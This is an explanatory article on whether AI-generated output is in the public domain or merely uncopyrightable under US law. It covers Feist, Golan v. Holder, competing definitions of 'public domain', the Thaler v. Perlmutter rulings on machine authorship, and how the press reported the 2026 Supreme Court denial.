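# Is AI-generated output in the public domain, or only uncopyrightable?

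## What "public domain" and "uncopyrightable" mean

The public domain is all the material that copyright does not protect. It includes novels whose copyright has expired, reports that US government employees write as part of their jobs and, in the most common usage, facts and ideas that copyright never covered. Material is uncopyrightable when a country's law never allows copyright in it, whatever its maker does. A telephone number is uncopyrightable, but an American novel from 1925 is not, because it had a copyright that has since expired.

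The difference began to matter in practice with generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code from an instruction called a prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) that copyright does not extend to purely AI-generated material. The Office's view is influential because it is the federal agency that registers copyright claims and advises Congress. Many people have inferred from its conclusion that everything made with AI is in the public domain and free to take.

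That claim goes further than the Office did. The Office's conclusion concerns output whose expression no human determined. A person who uses AI as a tool and still shapes the expression has a copyright in that contribution. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, with the registration covering the human author's part. The claim also depends on what "public domain" means. In the broad sense, it means everything that copyright does not protect in a given country, which in the United States includes wholly AI-generated output. In a narrower sense, it means only works that had copyright, or could have had it, and lost it. Under that definition, wholly AI-generated output is uncopyrightable but not in the public domain. The broad sense is the usual one when the phrase is used on its own.

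### When copyright begins

Under the United States Copyright Act of 1976, copyright covers "original works of authorship" from the moment someone fixes them in a tangible medium, such as paper, film or a hard disk. *Public Domain Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Center for the Study of the Public Domain at Duke University's law school, gives writing the work down, pressing the shutter button and hitting "save" as examples of that moment. It adds that the author doesn't need a copyright notice or registration for copyright to apply.

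Fixation is rarely in doubt with AI output, since the file exists. Originality and authorship are harder, and the leading authority on both is *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court defined an original work as one that its author created independently, without copying, and that has at least a minimal degree of creativity. This bar is low and does not require novelty. If two poets who know nothing of each other compose identical poems, both poems are copyrightable. The Court also held that the Constitution requires originality, because it lets Congress grant exclusive rights only to "Authors" in their "Writings", so Congress cannot remove the requirement by statute.

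The Court took its definition of "author" from *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, an 1884 case about a photograph, which defined an author as the one "to whom anything owes its origin". Although the photographer used a machine, he qualified as the author because he had posed the sitter and chosen the costume and draperies. US authorities hold that the author must be a human being, and courts have since considered this rule in cases involving AI. The author is normally also the first owner of the copyright. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Definitions*, the main exception is the work made for hire, where the law treats the employer or commissioning party as the author.

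### What copyright leaves out

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, images or sounds that an author chose. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle or discovery, however the author presents it. Copyright does not protect facts, because nobody originates them. It also does not protect titles, names, short phrases or bare lists of ingredients.

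A copyrighted work thus contains unprotected material. The Center for the Study of the Public Domain gives the example of a folk song about climate change. The songwriter owns the original lyrics and melody, but anyone may use the facts about rising temperatures, the stock elements of the folk genre and any lines they borrowed from a Victorian poem.

*Feist* concerned a telephone directory with about 7,700 white-pages listings, published by Rural Telephone Service, a utility in northwest Kansas. Feist Publications was compiling a larger directory covering 11 service areas and offered to pay each telephone company for its listings. Only Rural refused, and Feist used its listings anyway. Feist's staff checked many of them and added street addresses, but 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory were identical to Rural's. Four of those were fictitious listings that Rural had planted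 to detect copying.

Although Feist had copied Rural's listings, Rural lost. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the names, towns and telephone numbers were "uncopyrightable facts" that existed before Rural reported them. A compiler can copyright an original selection or arrangement of facts, but Rural had listed every subscriber in alphabetical order, which the Court called "practically inevitable". Some lower courts had protected compilations as a reward for hard work, but the Court rejected this "sweat of the brow" doctrine because copyright rewards originality, not effort.

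Feist conceded that Rural's directory as a whole had a valid copyright, since it contained a foreword and original material in the yellow-pages advertisements. Rural owned a copyright in the book but not in the listings that filled much of it. Asking whether a whole book or picture is "copyrighted" is therefore often too coarse, because some parts may be protected and others not. This applies to a comic with AI-generated panels as much as to a telephone book.

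### What registration adds, and what a refusal means

When the Copyright Office registers a copyright claim, it records the claim but does not create the copyright. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019, reproduced on the website of WIPO, the UN intellectual property agency), the Supreme Court explained that an author gains exclusive rights as soon as the work exists and that those rights "exist apart from registration". Registration mainly adds access to the courts, because the owner of a US work generally cannot sue for infringement until the Office has acted on the claim. Once the Office registers it, the owner can recover for infringement both before and after registration, according to the official summary of the decision on FindLaw.

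Anyone who copies an unregistered photograph, assuming that lack of registration puts it in the public domain, is therefore making a possibly expensive mistake. The photographer can register the copyright later and sue over the earlier copying.

A refusal is not final either. Under section 411(a) of title 17 of the U.S. Code, *Registration and civil infringement actions*, an applicant whom the Office has turned down may still sue an alleged infringer, and the court then decides whether a copyright exists. The applicant must have delivered the application, the fee and a copy of the work in proper form, and must serve notice of the suit, with a copy of the complaint, on the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office. An applicant can also sue the Office over the refusal. When the Office declines to register an AI-generated picture, it gives an expert agency's reading of the law. The refusal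 does not move the picture into the public domain, because the picture either had a copyright from the start or never had one.

### Five routes into the public domain

*The Public Domain*, from Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind a widely used set of free copyright licenses, lists four ways a work can enter the public domain: its copyright expires, it never qualified for copyright, its creator dedicates it to the public domain, or its owner failed to comply with formalities. The list is a good one, but the works that never qualified include two quite different kinds that are worth separating.

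The most familiar way for a work to enter the public domain is for its copyright to expire. Authors Alliance, a writers' organization, explains that copyright in works published in the United States before 1978 lasts at most 95 years, running to the end of the calendar year. Works first published in 1929 therefore entered the public domain on January 1, 2025, and those from 1930 followed a year later. Sound recordings have somewhat longer terms. For newer works by individual authors, copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

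Far more works once lost copyright because their owners did not comply with formalities. For most of American history, an author had to print a copyright notice on published copies, register the work and renew the registration after a first term, which was 28 years for much of the twentieth century. Congress dropped the renewal requirement for new works in 1976 and the notice requirement in 1988, and made renewal automatic for older works in 1992. The Center for the Study of the Public Domain cites estimates that 90 percent of works carried no notice and that owners failed to renew 85 percent of the copyrights that did exist. These figures are rough, but even if the true rates were half as high, an enormous amount of twentieth-century writing entered the public domain because someone omitted the notice or missed the renewal deadline.

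Works of the US government have no copyright because of a statutory exclusion. A census report written by a federal employee is an original work with a human author, but Congress has chosen to give it no copyright. The rule covers only what officers and employees prepare as part of their official duties. As the University of Oregon's *What is the public domain?* points out, a contractor who writes for the government may hold a copyright, depending on the contract.

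Rural's listings were ineligible for copyright because they had no author in the relevant sense. Notice or renewal would not have protected them, and Congress did not need to pass a law to exclude them. Wholly AI-generated output is also ineligible under current US law, for a slightly different reason. A listing is a fact that somebody found, while a generated picture is new and may be elaborate, but no person originated its expression.

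The last route is dedication, in which a rightsholder gives up copyright to the public. Rightsholders usually do this with CC0, a standard public-domain dedication that Creative Commons publishes. A person who has no copyright in an image has nothing to dedicate. Dedication also differs from licensing, since open-source software and most material under Creative Commons licenses remain in copyright, which is why the owner can enforce the license conditions.

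### *Golan v. Holder* and the way back out

Material can leave the public domain as well as enter it. In *Golan v. Holder* (2012), the US Supreme Court upheld a 1994 statute that gave US copyright to many foreign works that Americans had been using freely. Congress passed the statute to comply with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. It covered works that were still in copyright in their home countries but lacked US protection because the United States had no copyright relations with the country of origin when they were published, because they were sound recordings from before 1972, or because their authors had not complied with US formalities.

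Orchestra conductors, musicians and publishers who relied on these works sued, arguing that a work that enters the public domain must stay there. The Court disagreed by six votes to two. It noted that the first Copyright Act, in 1790, had protected books and maps that people had been free to reprint, and held that the public domain is not "a territory that works may never exit". To soften the change, the statute imposed no liability for earlier uses, gave existing users a grace period, and let the makers of adaptations keep using them if they paid reasonable compensation. It did not apply to works whose full term had expired.

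Part of the argument concerned works that had never had a US copyright. The Constitution allows exclusive rights only for "limited Times", and the challengers argued that Congress had in effect given the excluded foreign works a term of zero, which had ended. The Court found "scant sense" in this, since a period of exclusivity has to begin before it can end. That reasoning leaves material that was never protected more exposed to new legislation than material whose copyright has expired. The Center for the Study of the Public Domain takes an even bleaker view, saying the decision makes the public domain public "only by sufferance".

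### The broad and the narrow usage

The best argument for the broad usage is that people who ask whether a work is in the public domain want to know whether they need a copyright owner's permission. They do not need it if there is no copyright, whether the right expired in 1950 or never existed. Courts often use the term this way. In *Feist* the U.S. Supreme Court quoted with approval an appeals court's statement that facts "are part of the public domain available to every person". In *Golan* the Court remarked that "restoration" was a misnomer because many of the works leaving the public domain had never had US protection, so it evidently counted works that were never protected as part of the public domain.

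Librarians and scholars mostly agree that the public domain includes works that never had copyright. Purdue University's *Overview and FAQ* defines it as all works that never had copyright protection or no longer have it. Hirtle (2012), in *When Is 1923 Going to Arrive and Other Complications*, also includes works that never had copyright, and describes the public domain as the natural state to which works return. Writers on AI have adopted this usage. Motoarcă, in *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art*, argues that AI-generated works should "remain in the public domain" for now, and Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, uses the phrase in arguing that generative AI outputs are not copyrightable.

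The narrow usage has less support in the reference works, but there is a respectable argument for it. Copyright attaches to works of authorship. If nobody authored an image, there is no work in the legal sense, and so nothing that could fall into the public domain. Article 18 of the Berne Convention is consistent with this argument, since it concerns works that have "fallen into the public domain" through the expiry of their term, though the mention of expiry may equally imply that works can fall into it in other ways. The narrow usage also has a practical advantage. When a museum marks a painting as public domain, a visitor reasonably infers that the painting had an author, that someone has checked the dates, and that nobody is likely to claim rights in it. None of those inferences is safe for a new AI-generated image. Calling the image "uncopyrightable" at least prompts readers to ask which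 country's law applies and how much of the image a human made.

Taken strictly, however, the narrow usage would exclude US government works, which never had copyright to lose. Yet Boise State University's *When U.S. Works Pass Into the Public Domain*, whose definition is among the narrower ones, lists them alongside expired and forfeited works, while leaving out ideas, facts and unoriginal material. The more defensible narrow definition therefore separates works from things that are not works, and it still places wholly AI-generated output outside the public domain.

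The U.S. Copyright Office's own definition fits neither usage cleanly. On the same page of *Definitions*, the Office places a work in the public domain if its protection has ended or "if it failed to meet the requirements for copyright protection". Those requirements include originality and authorship, which points to the broad usage. But the sentence is about a "work of authorship", and in the next one the Office tells readers they need no permission from the "former copyright owner". Unoriginal or authorless material never had a copyright owner. The passage could be read as covering only works such as old books whose publishers forgot the copyright notice, which would make it consistent and fairly narrow. More probably, the drafters had ordinary works in mind and did not consider images without an author. On either reading, the definition does not settle whether AI output is in the public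 domain.

In *Enriching Discourse on Public Domains*, Samuelson (2006) gives reasons not to expect agreement on what "public domain" means. Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, had assumed that there was one correct definition, but then found thirteen in the law reviews. The first covers books, images and other "information artifacts" free of intellectual property rights, which she nicknames the public domain of "the ineligibles and the expireds". A generated image would easily fit this definition. The second, which is the most common, adds ideas, facts and laws of nature. Samuelson advises accepting that there are several public domains and putting an adjective before the phrase to show which one is meant.

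Her survey also shows a second ambiguity, over which rights a work must be free of to be in the public domain. *Black's Law Dictionary*, which she quotes, requires freedom from all intellectual property rights, including patents and trademarks, while Purdue and Hirtle consider only copyright. Penn State's *Public Domain Works* also uses the copyright-only definition, and warns that other laws and agreements may still restrict the use of a public domain work. For example, an image without copyright can still show a trademarked logo or a real person's face. Such an image is in the public domain under the copyright-only definition, though risky to use, but it may not be under the dictionary's definition.

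### A novel, a photograph and a generated image

Three items that people commonly call public domain have different legal positions. The first is a novel by a British author, published in London in 1890, with no separately copyrighted American edition. The second is a photograph that the photographer has dedicated to the public domain with CC0. The third is an unedited image that an AI generated from a one-line prompt.

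| | British novel of 1890 | Dedicated photograph | Image from a one-line prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there ever a copyright owner? | Yes in Britain. Not in the United States, which excluded foreign works until 1891 | Yes, the photographer | No, on the Copyright Office's view of US law |
| Did anyone choose to give rights up? | No | Yes | No; there was nothing to give up |
| Who could sue in the US today for copying it? | Nobody, as to the 1890 text | Not the photographer for copyright infringement; others might have other claims | Nobody who owns the image as such, but possibly the owner of an older work that it resembles |
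| Does the status hold abroad? | In most countries, depending on when the author died | Largely, though countries may interpret the dedication differently | Not reliably, since national laws differ on AI output |
| Can the status change? | Very unlikely | The dedication is meant to be permanent | Yes, through a court ruling, new legislation or better technology |

The novel is the item most readers would call public domain without hesitation, but it never had a copyright in the United States. The 1994 statute does not help its author's heirs, because a restored copyright lasts only for what would have remained of the normal term, and even a 95-year term from 1890 would have ended in 1985. Abroad, the answer depends on when the author died. Creative Commons notes that terms run from 50 years after death in most countries to as much as 100. If the novelist died in 1935, a 70-year term ended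 in 2005, but a 100-year term would last until 2035.

Someone owned the rights to the photograph and publicly gave them up, and a later user can look for evidence of both. But in some foreign countries, an author's moral rights, such as the right to credit, outlast the copyright, and a photographer may not be able to waive them all. Someone who creatively retouches the picture gains a copyright in the additions, though not in the original.

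The generated image has no such history for a user to check. Its status depends on how it was made, which outsiders usually cannot see. The same picture would have a different status if a person had drawn it. Someone who claims to have contributed more than the one-line prompt can apply for registration and, if refused, take the claim to court.

Congress could also try to change the law. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Golan*, Congress has repeatedly extended copyright to new categories, including photographs in 1865, motion pictures in 1912 and architectural works in 1990. Samuelson distinguishes a constitutional public domain, which Congress may not enclose, from a "privatizable" one, which it may. Semiconductor chip layouts were in the privatizable domain until 1984, when Congress created a sui generis right for them (a special exclusive right outside copyright). It did the same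 for boat hulls in 1998. It is unclear which domain wholly AI-generated output belongs to. If originality and authorship are constitutional conditions, as *Feist* holds, Congress may be unable to grant an ordinary copyright in something that no human authored. Scholars have disagreed since *Feist* about whether Congress could protect unoriginal databases with another kind of right, and the same disagreement would arise over AI.

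In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office asked the public whether the Constitution permits copyright in AI-generated material and whether a sui generis right would be desirable. In 2025 it concluded that nobody had made the case for either form of new protection. Its view that prompts alone give a user too little control to be the output's author is more tentative, because it rests expressly on how "current generally available technology" works. An image generator that followed prompts closely enough could therefore change the answer without a new statute.

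## Thaler v. Perlmutter: a picture said to have no human author

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is the leading American case on whether a machine can be an author in copyright law. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, owns an AI system he calls the Creativity Machine. He tried to register a picture it had generated, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", and told the Copyright Office that no human had made it. The Office refused to register it. A federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and so did the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) on March 18, 2025.

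### What Thaler wrote on the form

Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, submitted the application on November 3, 2018. The Justice Department lawyer Munnelly (2022), in *Notice of Filing Administrative Record*, gave the district court a copy. In the space for the author, the entry is "Creativity Machine". The description of what the author created is "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine". Thaler named himself as the copyright claimant, and where the form asks how the copyright passed from the author to the claimant, the answer is "Ownership of the machine". He also marked the picture as a work made for hire and gave the machine's domicile as the United States. (The D.C. Circuit dated the application to May 19, 2019, which is the date on the form for the Office's registration decision.)

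An examiner refused the claim in August 2019 because the picture lacked human authorship. Abbott asked the Office to reconsider that September and again in May 2020. He did not dispute the facts, and wrote in both requests, "It is correct that the present submission lacks traditional human authorship". He argued that the human authorship requirement was unconstitutional and had no basis in the statute or the case law. He accepted that the AI should not own a copyright, since machines cannot own property, and proposed that the copyright go to the machine's owner.

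Abbott also criticized the rule in his first letter, pointing out that the Office knew a machine had made the picture only because Thaler had disclosed it. Anyone else with a valuable AI-generated picture could name themselves as the author, and the Office would probably never find out.

The Office's Review Board, which hears the last internal appeal, rejected the claim on February 14, 2022. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*, the Board accepted Thaler's statement that the picture had no human contribution, so it considered only whether the human authorship requirement was valid. It expressly declined to say how much human involvement in a machine-generated work would be enough for copyright.

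### The district court's ruling

Thaler then sued the Office and its head, Shira Perlmutter, under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review federal agencies' decisions. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Howell (2023) ruled against him and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". She noted that the 1909 copyright statute had let a "person" secure copyright, and she found no sign that Congress meant to change this when it replaced that statute in 1976.

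Howell also relied on earlier disputes over supposedly nonhuman authors. One appeals court held that a book its followers attributed to celestial beings was copyrightable, but only because people had chosen the questions to ask the beings and had selected and arranged the answers. Another refused copyright in a living garden because it owed its form to the forces of nature, even though an artist had planned the initial planting. Thaler could cite no case in which a court had recognized copyright in a work that originated with a nonhuman.

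Much of Thaler's argument was that the copyright should belong to him, either because the owner of a machine owns what it produces or because the machine had worked for him. Howell thought this "put the cart before the horse", because the Office had decided that no copyright existed, so there was nothing for Thaler to acquire. She wrote that if the Office correctly refuses a claim for lack of copyrightable subject matter, the work "was never subject to copyright protection at all".

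In court, Thaler also claimed a larger role for himself, saying that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI" and that it operated only at his direction. Howell found that this contradicted everything Thaler had told the Office. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the information the agency had, so the new account came too late.

### Why the appeal court read "author" to mean a human

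The D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) is the more authoritative decision, and its reasoning has a different emphasis. Judge Millett, writing for a three-judge panel, held that the Copyright Act requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The Act doesn't define "author", so the court inferred the meaning from six provisions that mention authors.

| Subject | Rule in the Copyright Act | The court's objection to a machine author |
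|---|---|---|
| Ownership, section 201(a) | The author owns the copyright from the start | A machine cannot own property |
| Lifespan, section 302 | Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years | A machine has no life or death in the ordinary sense |
| Heirs, section 203(a)(2) | After the author's death, the surviving spouse, children or grandchildren can exercise the author's right to end earlier transfers | A machine has no family |
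| Signature, section 204(a) | An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document | A machine has no signature, nor the legal capacity to authenticate one |
| Domicile, section 104(a) | Unpublished works are protected whatever the author's nationality or domicile | A machine has neither |
| Intention, section 101 | The authors of a joint work must intend to merge their contributions | A machine intends nothing |

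The court then considered how the Copyright Act refers to machines. Section 101 defines a computer program as a set of instructions for bringing about a result, and gives "machine" the same definition as "device" and "process". Section 117 covers the owner of a machine who needs it maintained or repaired. In all these passages, a machine is a tool that somebody owns and uses. If "machine" replaced "author" throughout, the Act would refer to a machine's widow and children, and "machine" would mean both the creator of a work and the creator's equipment. The court gave this more weight than the dictionary definition Thaler had cited, in which an author is "one that originates or creates something".

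The domicile provision is weak evidence because it makes domicile irrelevant to unpublished works. The lifespan provision has an exception for works made for hire, which are protected for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. In his later *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court, Abbott presented this exception as proof that Congress had provided for nonhuman authors. The D.C. Circuit saw the fixed terms as an approximation of how long a human might live.

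The court also raised an objection to this method itself. Many human authors have no children, and some have no settled home. Married women in the nineteenth century were a harder example. The law of coverture prevented them from owning copyrights, but they wrote books that were eligible for copyright. In 1892 the Supreme Court recognized a Mrs. Terhune as the author of her book in an infringement case, although as a married woman she could not own property.

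The D.C. Circuit replied that the current Act, "taken as a whole", makes the most sense if authors are human, and that it did not treat any single provision as a necessary condition of authorship. This is a reasonable way to read a statute, but it weakens the court's earlier statement that an entity unable to own property cannot be an author under the Act. After the concession about married women, that statement is best read as one piece of evidence among several. The cumulative argument still holds, because a person may lack one or two of the listed attributes, while a machine lacks all of them.

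### The Copyright Office's practice and the CONTU report

The court's second argument was historical. Courts presume that when Congress reuses a term with a settled meaning, it intends to keep that meaning, so the court asked what "author" meant to copyright specialists by 1976.

The Copyright Office first discussed computers as possible authors in its 1966 annual report. It described the "crucial question" as whether a work was basically one of human authorship, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument". *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the government's answer to Thaler's Supreme Court petition, quotes the alternative, in which the traditional elements of authorship were "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine". The Office adopted a firmer rule in 1973, in the first edition of its practice manual, the *Compendium*,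 which required a work to owe its origin to "a human agent".

In 1974, Congress set up a commission to examine subjects that included works made with automatic systems. Its name was the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works, or CONTU. The Library of Congress published summaries of the commission's meetings before the 1976 Act passed, and the D.C. Circuit found no suggestion in them that a computer could be an author. In its final report, CONTU saw "no reasonable basis for considering that a computer in any way contributes authorship". It compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, an "inert instrument" that works only when a human activates it and does only what it is directed to do.

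CONTU's final report appeared in 1978, two years after the Act, so Congress could not have relied on it when it passed the Act. The court answered that the report reflected what experts already thought in 1976. It added that Congress read CONTU's advice and then amended the Act's provision on computer programs in 1980 without changing the rules on authorship.

In his petition, Abbott dismissed the 1966 passage as "the musings of a former Register of Copyrights" and complained that the Office had never defined the "traditional elements of authorship". He has a point about the 1966 passage, because the Register was describing "difficult questions" that were only beginning to emerge. The 1973 rule is better evidence of a settled meaning, and nothing Abbott cited from the period suggests otherwise.

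CONTU's description of computers is harder to apply to generative AI, which often produces results that its user did not specify. That matters little here because the court was establishing what Congress meant by "author" in 1976. But the description may cause difficulty for the Office in other cases. If a computer is only an inert instrument, then the person who operates it seems to be the author of whatever it produces, and the Office does not accept that for images made from prompts alone.

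### "Considered the author"

Thaler's most serious statutory argument came from the rule on works made for hire. Under section 201(b), an employer is "considered the author" of what an employee creates on the job. Corporations have qualified as authors in this way for more than a century, and like machines, they have no lifespan or family. Thaler argued that if the Act already allows nonhuman authors, the six provisions in the table cannot show that all authors are human.

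The D.C. Circuit answered that the word "considered" does "the critical work". On its reading, a human being first creates the work, and the law then immediately transfers the authorship and the copyright to the employer. If Congress had wanted corporations to be authors in the ordinary sense, it could have written that employers "are" the author. By writing that they are "considered" the author, it treated them as something they otherwise would not be. This is a fine distinction to rest on one word, but it fits how such works are made, since people have always created a company's films and manuals. In 2020 the Office had told Abbott that its rule covers "any human being that prepares a work on behalf of an organizational author".

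Thaler also applied the rule more directly, arguing that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee and that he should therefore be considered the author of its picture. The court rejected this argument because copyright covers only "original works of authorship", and works made for hire must also meet that condition. The rule on employers determines who owns a copyright and cannot create one where no human authored the work.

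The Review Board and Howell had also reasoned that the Creativity Machine could not enter into an employment contract or sign an agreement. Under the Act, a work is made for hire only if an employee makes it within the scope of "his or her employment" or the parties sign a written agreement. The Board concluded that the picture was neither a "work of authorship" nor made "for hire".

Abbott replied in his petition that a company registering a work made for hire does not have to disclose any involvement by a natural person. If he is right, the Office has no routine way to check that a human created a corporate work. But this weakness in enforcement does not show that a work without a human creator would qualify for copyright.

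### Works made with AI assistance

Thaler warned that the human authorship requirement would discourage people from building and using creative AI. The court thought he had misunderstood the requirement's scope. It said the rule requires only a human author, who may be the person who built, ran or used the AI system, and does not prohibit copyright in work "made by or with the assistance of artificial intelligence". The court noted that the Office had registered works by people who used AI, and cited a ruling that film companies may copyright work made with motion-capture software.

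This passage contradicts the claim that everything made with AI is in the public domain. According to the D.C. Circuit, the use of AI does not by itself determine whether a work can be copyrighted, because that also depends on what a person contributed. The court's list of possible authors includes the person who created the AI system as well as the person who used it, although the court did not say what either would have to do to qualify.

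The court acknowledged that people disagree about how much AI can contribute to a copyrightable work. It mentioned the Office's refusal to register the AI-generated images in a comic book, and the Motion Picture Association's criticism of the Office's approach. But it called those disagreements "neither here nor there" because Thaler had named a machine as the sole author. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the judgment, welcomes the result but predicts that the requirement's practical effect "will be thin". That seems right for applicants willing to claim a creative role, and few have Thaler's reasons for denying one.

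The court observed that the Creativity Machine does not respond to incentives, so refusing it a copyright will not make it produce less. If machines one day do respond to incentives, like the android Data in *Star Trek*, the court said Congress and the Copyright Office can deal with the question then. It left Thaler's other policy arguments to Congress as well.

### What the courts did not decide

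The Office had also argued that the Constitution requires a human author. The D.C. Circuit did not decide that question because the statute was enough to resolve the case. The ruling therefore leaves open whether Congress could give ordinary copyright to machine-made works by statute.

The D.C. Circuit also did not decide Thaler's argument that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. Howell had found that he waived this argument by not making it to the Copyright Office. To revive it on appeal, he needed to explain why she was wrong, but he wrote only one sentence on the subject in his opening brief, blaming "a misunderstanding of the record below". The court held that this bare assertion was not enough.

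The waiver was more than a technicality. Abbott's first letter to the Office had mentioned that Thaler was the AI's "user and programmer", but in a passage about who should own the copyright, and the same letter denied that the picture had traditional human authorship. Abbott still tried to hold both positions in the Supreme Court, where his petition says that Thaler "specifically disclaimed a traditional authorial contribution", and later that the picture undisputedly "owes its origin" to him.

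The courts also left open how much human input makes someone the author of AI output. Howell expected "challenging questions" about this and said that Thaler's case was "not nearly so complex". The law firm Faegre Drinker writes in *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) that, after the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case, it appears settled that a machine cannot be the recognized author, while the extent of a human user's protection awaits other litigation.

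### From "never eligible" to "public domain"

Howell wrote that the picture "was never eligible for copyright". Neither she nor the D.C. Circuit used the phrase "public domain". In the case file, the phrase comes from Thaler's side. Abbott complained in his first letter to the Office that computer-generated works "now automatically enter the public domain", and gave this as a reason to change the rule.

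If the picture is as Thaler described it, Abbott's description is correct for the United States in the broad sense of "public domain" but wrong in the narrow sense, because under the courts' reasoning the picture was never a work of authorship. The word "enter" fits badly in either sense, since neither the refusal to register the picture nor the court rulings changed its status.

Suppose an American company prints the picture on posters without asking Thaler. On the facts he gave the Copyright Office, the company infringes no copyright and owes him nothing. It gains no copyright in the picture either, so a competitor may sell identical posters.

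The company's position is strong but not completely secure. Section 411(a) lets an applicant sue for infringement after a refusal, and Thaler could try to argue in such a suit that he was the author all along. Howell excluded his new facts under a rule about reviewing agency decisions, which would not automatically apply there. But Thaler would have to explain why he told the Office, on the form and again in two letters, that a machine had made the picture autonomously. Those statements would be strong evidence for the company.

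The lack of copyright also does not give anyone a right to Thaler's own prints. Sauer and his colleagues accept that owning the machine might support a claim to physical copies of its pictures, which the Act treats separately from copyright, but they deny that it gives Thaler any copyright in the images. The answer may differ outside the United States. Abbott pointed out to the Office in 2019 that British law makes special provision for computer-generated works.

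The case is much less reassuring for someone who wants to copy a different AI-generated picture. The courts relied on Thaler's own statements that no human had shaped the picture, and did not examine the picture itself to determine this. Most AI-generated pictures come with no such statement, and the person who made one may have edited it heavily or may claim to have directed every detail. *Thaler* applies to a picture with no human author, but the copier still has to find out whether a particular picture had one.

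The decision also differed greatly from a dedication. According to the courts, Thaler had no copyright to surrender, and he never offered to surrender one. He named himself as the claimant on the original form. In *Appellant's Opening Brief*, Abbott and Lamoureux (2024) called him "the Only Possible Owner" of the copyright and gave several alternative grounds, including his ownership of the machine and a right of first possession. In the Supreme Court, Abbott still described the picture as Thaler's "rightful property". Naming the machine as the author was part of Thaler's claim, since he said its rights had passed to him.

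Anyone who uses "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" therefore does so without Thaler's permission, relying entirely on the rule that he could not own the copyright he wanted. If Congress created a right in machine-made pictures and applied it to existing ones, as it did for foreign works in 1994, Thaler would not have waived any claim to it.

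## How the press reported the Thaler case

On March 2, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Stephen Thaler's appeal, so it did not rule on the case. The lower courts had ruled only on a picture that Thaler said no human had made. Several outlets misreported the Supreme Court's refusal as a ruling that AI art cannot have copyright, and some writers concluded that everything made with AI is now in the public domain.

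### What the Supreme Court did on March 2, 2026

A party that loses in a federal appeals court can ask the Supreme Court to review the case by petitioning for a writ of certiorari. The Court takes a case only if at least four of its nine justices vote to hear it. Thaler filed his petition in October 2025. The government waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response anyway, which suggests that at least one justice wanted a closer look. The docket for Thaler's appeal from the D.C. Circuit lists the petition as denied. *Supreme Court Declines Case About Copyrights for Material Created by AI* (Vadum, 2026) reports that the order was unsigned and unexplained, and that no justice dissented.

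The denial left the D.C. Circuit's 2025 judgment in place and made it final for Thaler and the Copyright Office. Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property scholar, explained in March 2026 on his blog, TechnoLlama, that a denial does not mean the justices agreed with the judgment and that it sets no national precedent. Lawyers at Morgan Lewis pointed out in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) that the Court can still take up the human authorship requirement in another case.

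The D.C. Circuit's ruling is binding precedent only in the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Judges elsewhere may find it persuasive or disagree with it. Jason Allen, who made a prize-winning image with AI, is suing the Copyright Office in Colorado, where the ruling is not binding. In practice the human authorship requirement applies nationwide because the Office imposes it on every applicant, as it did before March 2.

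The conservative organization Phyllis Schlafly Eagles had asked the Supreme Court for almost exactly the ruling that some outlets later reported. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* reports that the organization and an allied group filed a brief in November 2025 asking the Court to take Thaler's case and confirm that AI-created works are not eligible for copyright. "Continued silence by the Court on this issue is no longer helpful," they wrote. The Court declined to take the case.

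### Headlines from 2023 to 2026

Judge Howell ruled against Thaler in August 2023, so reporters could fairly write that a judge "ruled", but there was a problem with how they described the subject of the ruling. The Verge's headline was *AI-generated art cannot be copyrighted, rules a US Federal Judge* (2023). Similar headlines came from a lawyers' magazine, ABA Journal (*Art generated by AI can't be copyrighted, DC court says*, 2023), a local television station, KERO (*Judge rules that AI-generated art can't be copyrighted*), and the art press (Pontone, *AI-Generated Artwork Not Eligible for Copyright, Judge Rules*, 2023).

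The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine published a more exact headline that month, *D.C. Federal District Court Holds Work Created Entirely by an AI System* (2023). The word "entirely" limits the claim to the kind of picture Howell had considered. Without it, a reader who thinks of any picture made with an image generator as "AI-generated" would take the ruling to cover all of them.

The D.C. Circuit's March 2025 decision was also a real ruling. A law-journal article on the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's website is titled *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright*. The title is accurate because the appeals court upheld the decision below, though "confirms" would have been the wrong word a year later.

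In March 2026, the choice of verb for the Supreme Court's action also became a problem. Reuters correctly reported that the Court had "declined on Monday to take up the issue", in a passage that a forum user quoted in *AI Art Remains Ineligible for Copyright As Supreme Court Declines to Hear Case*. The photography site PetaPixel was just as careful in *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026). The technology site The Decoder went further in *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*, explaining that the case covered only the extreme situation in which the applicant names the machine as the creator.

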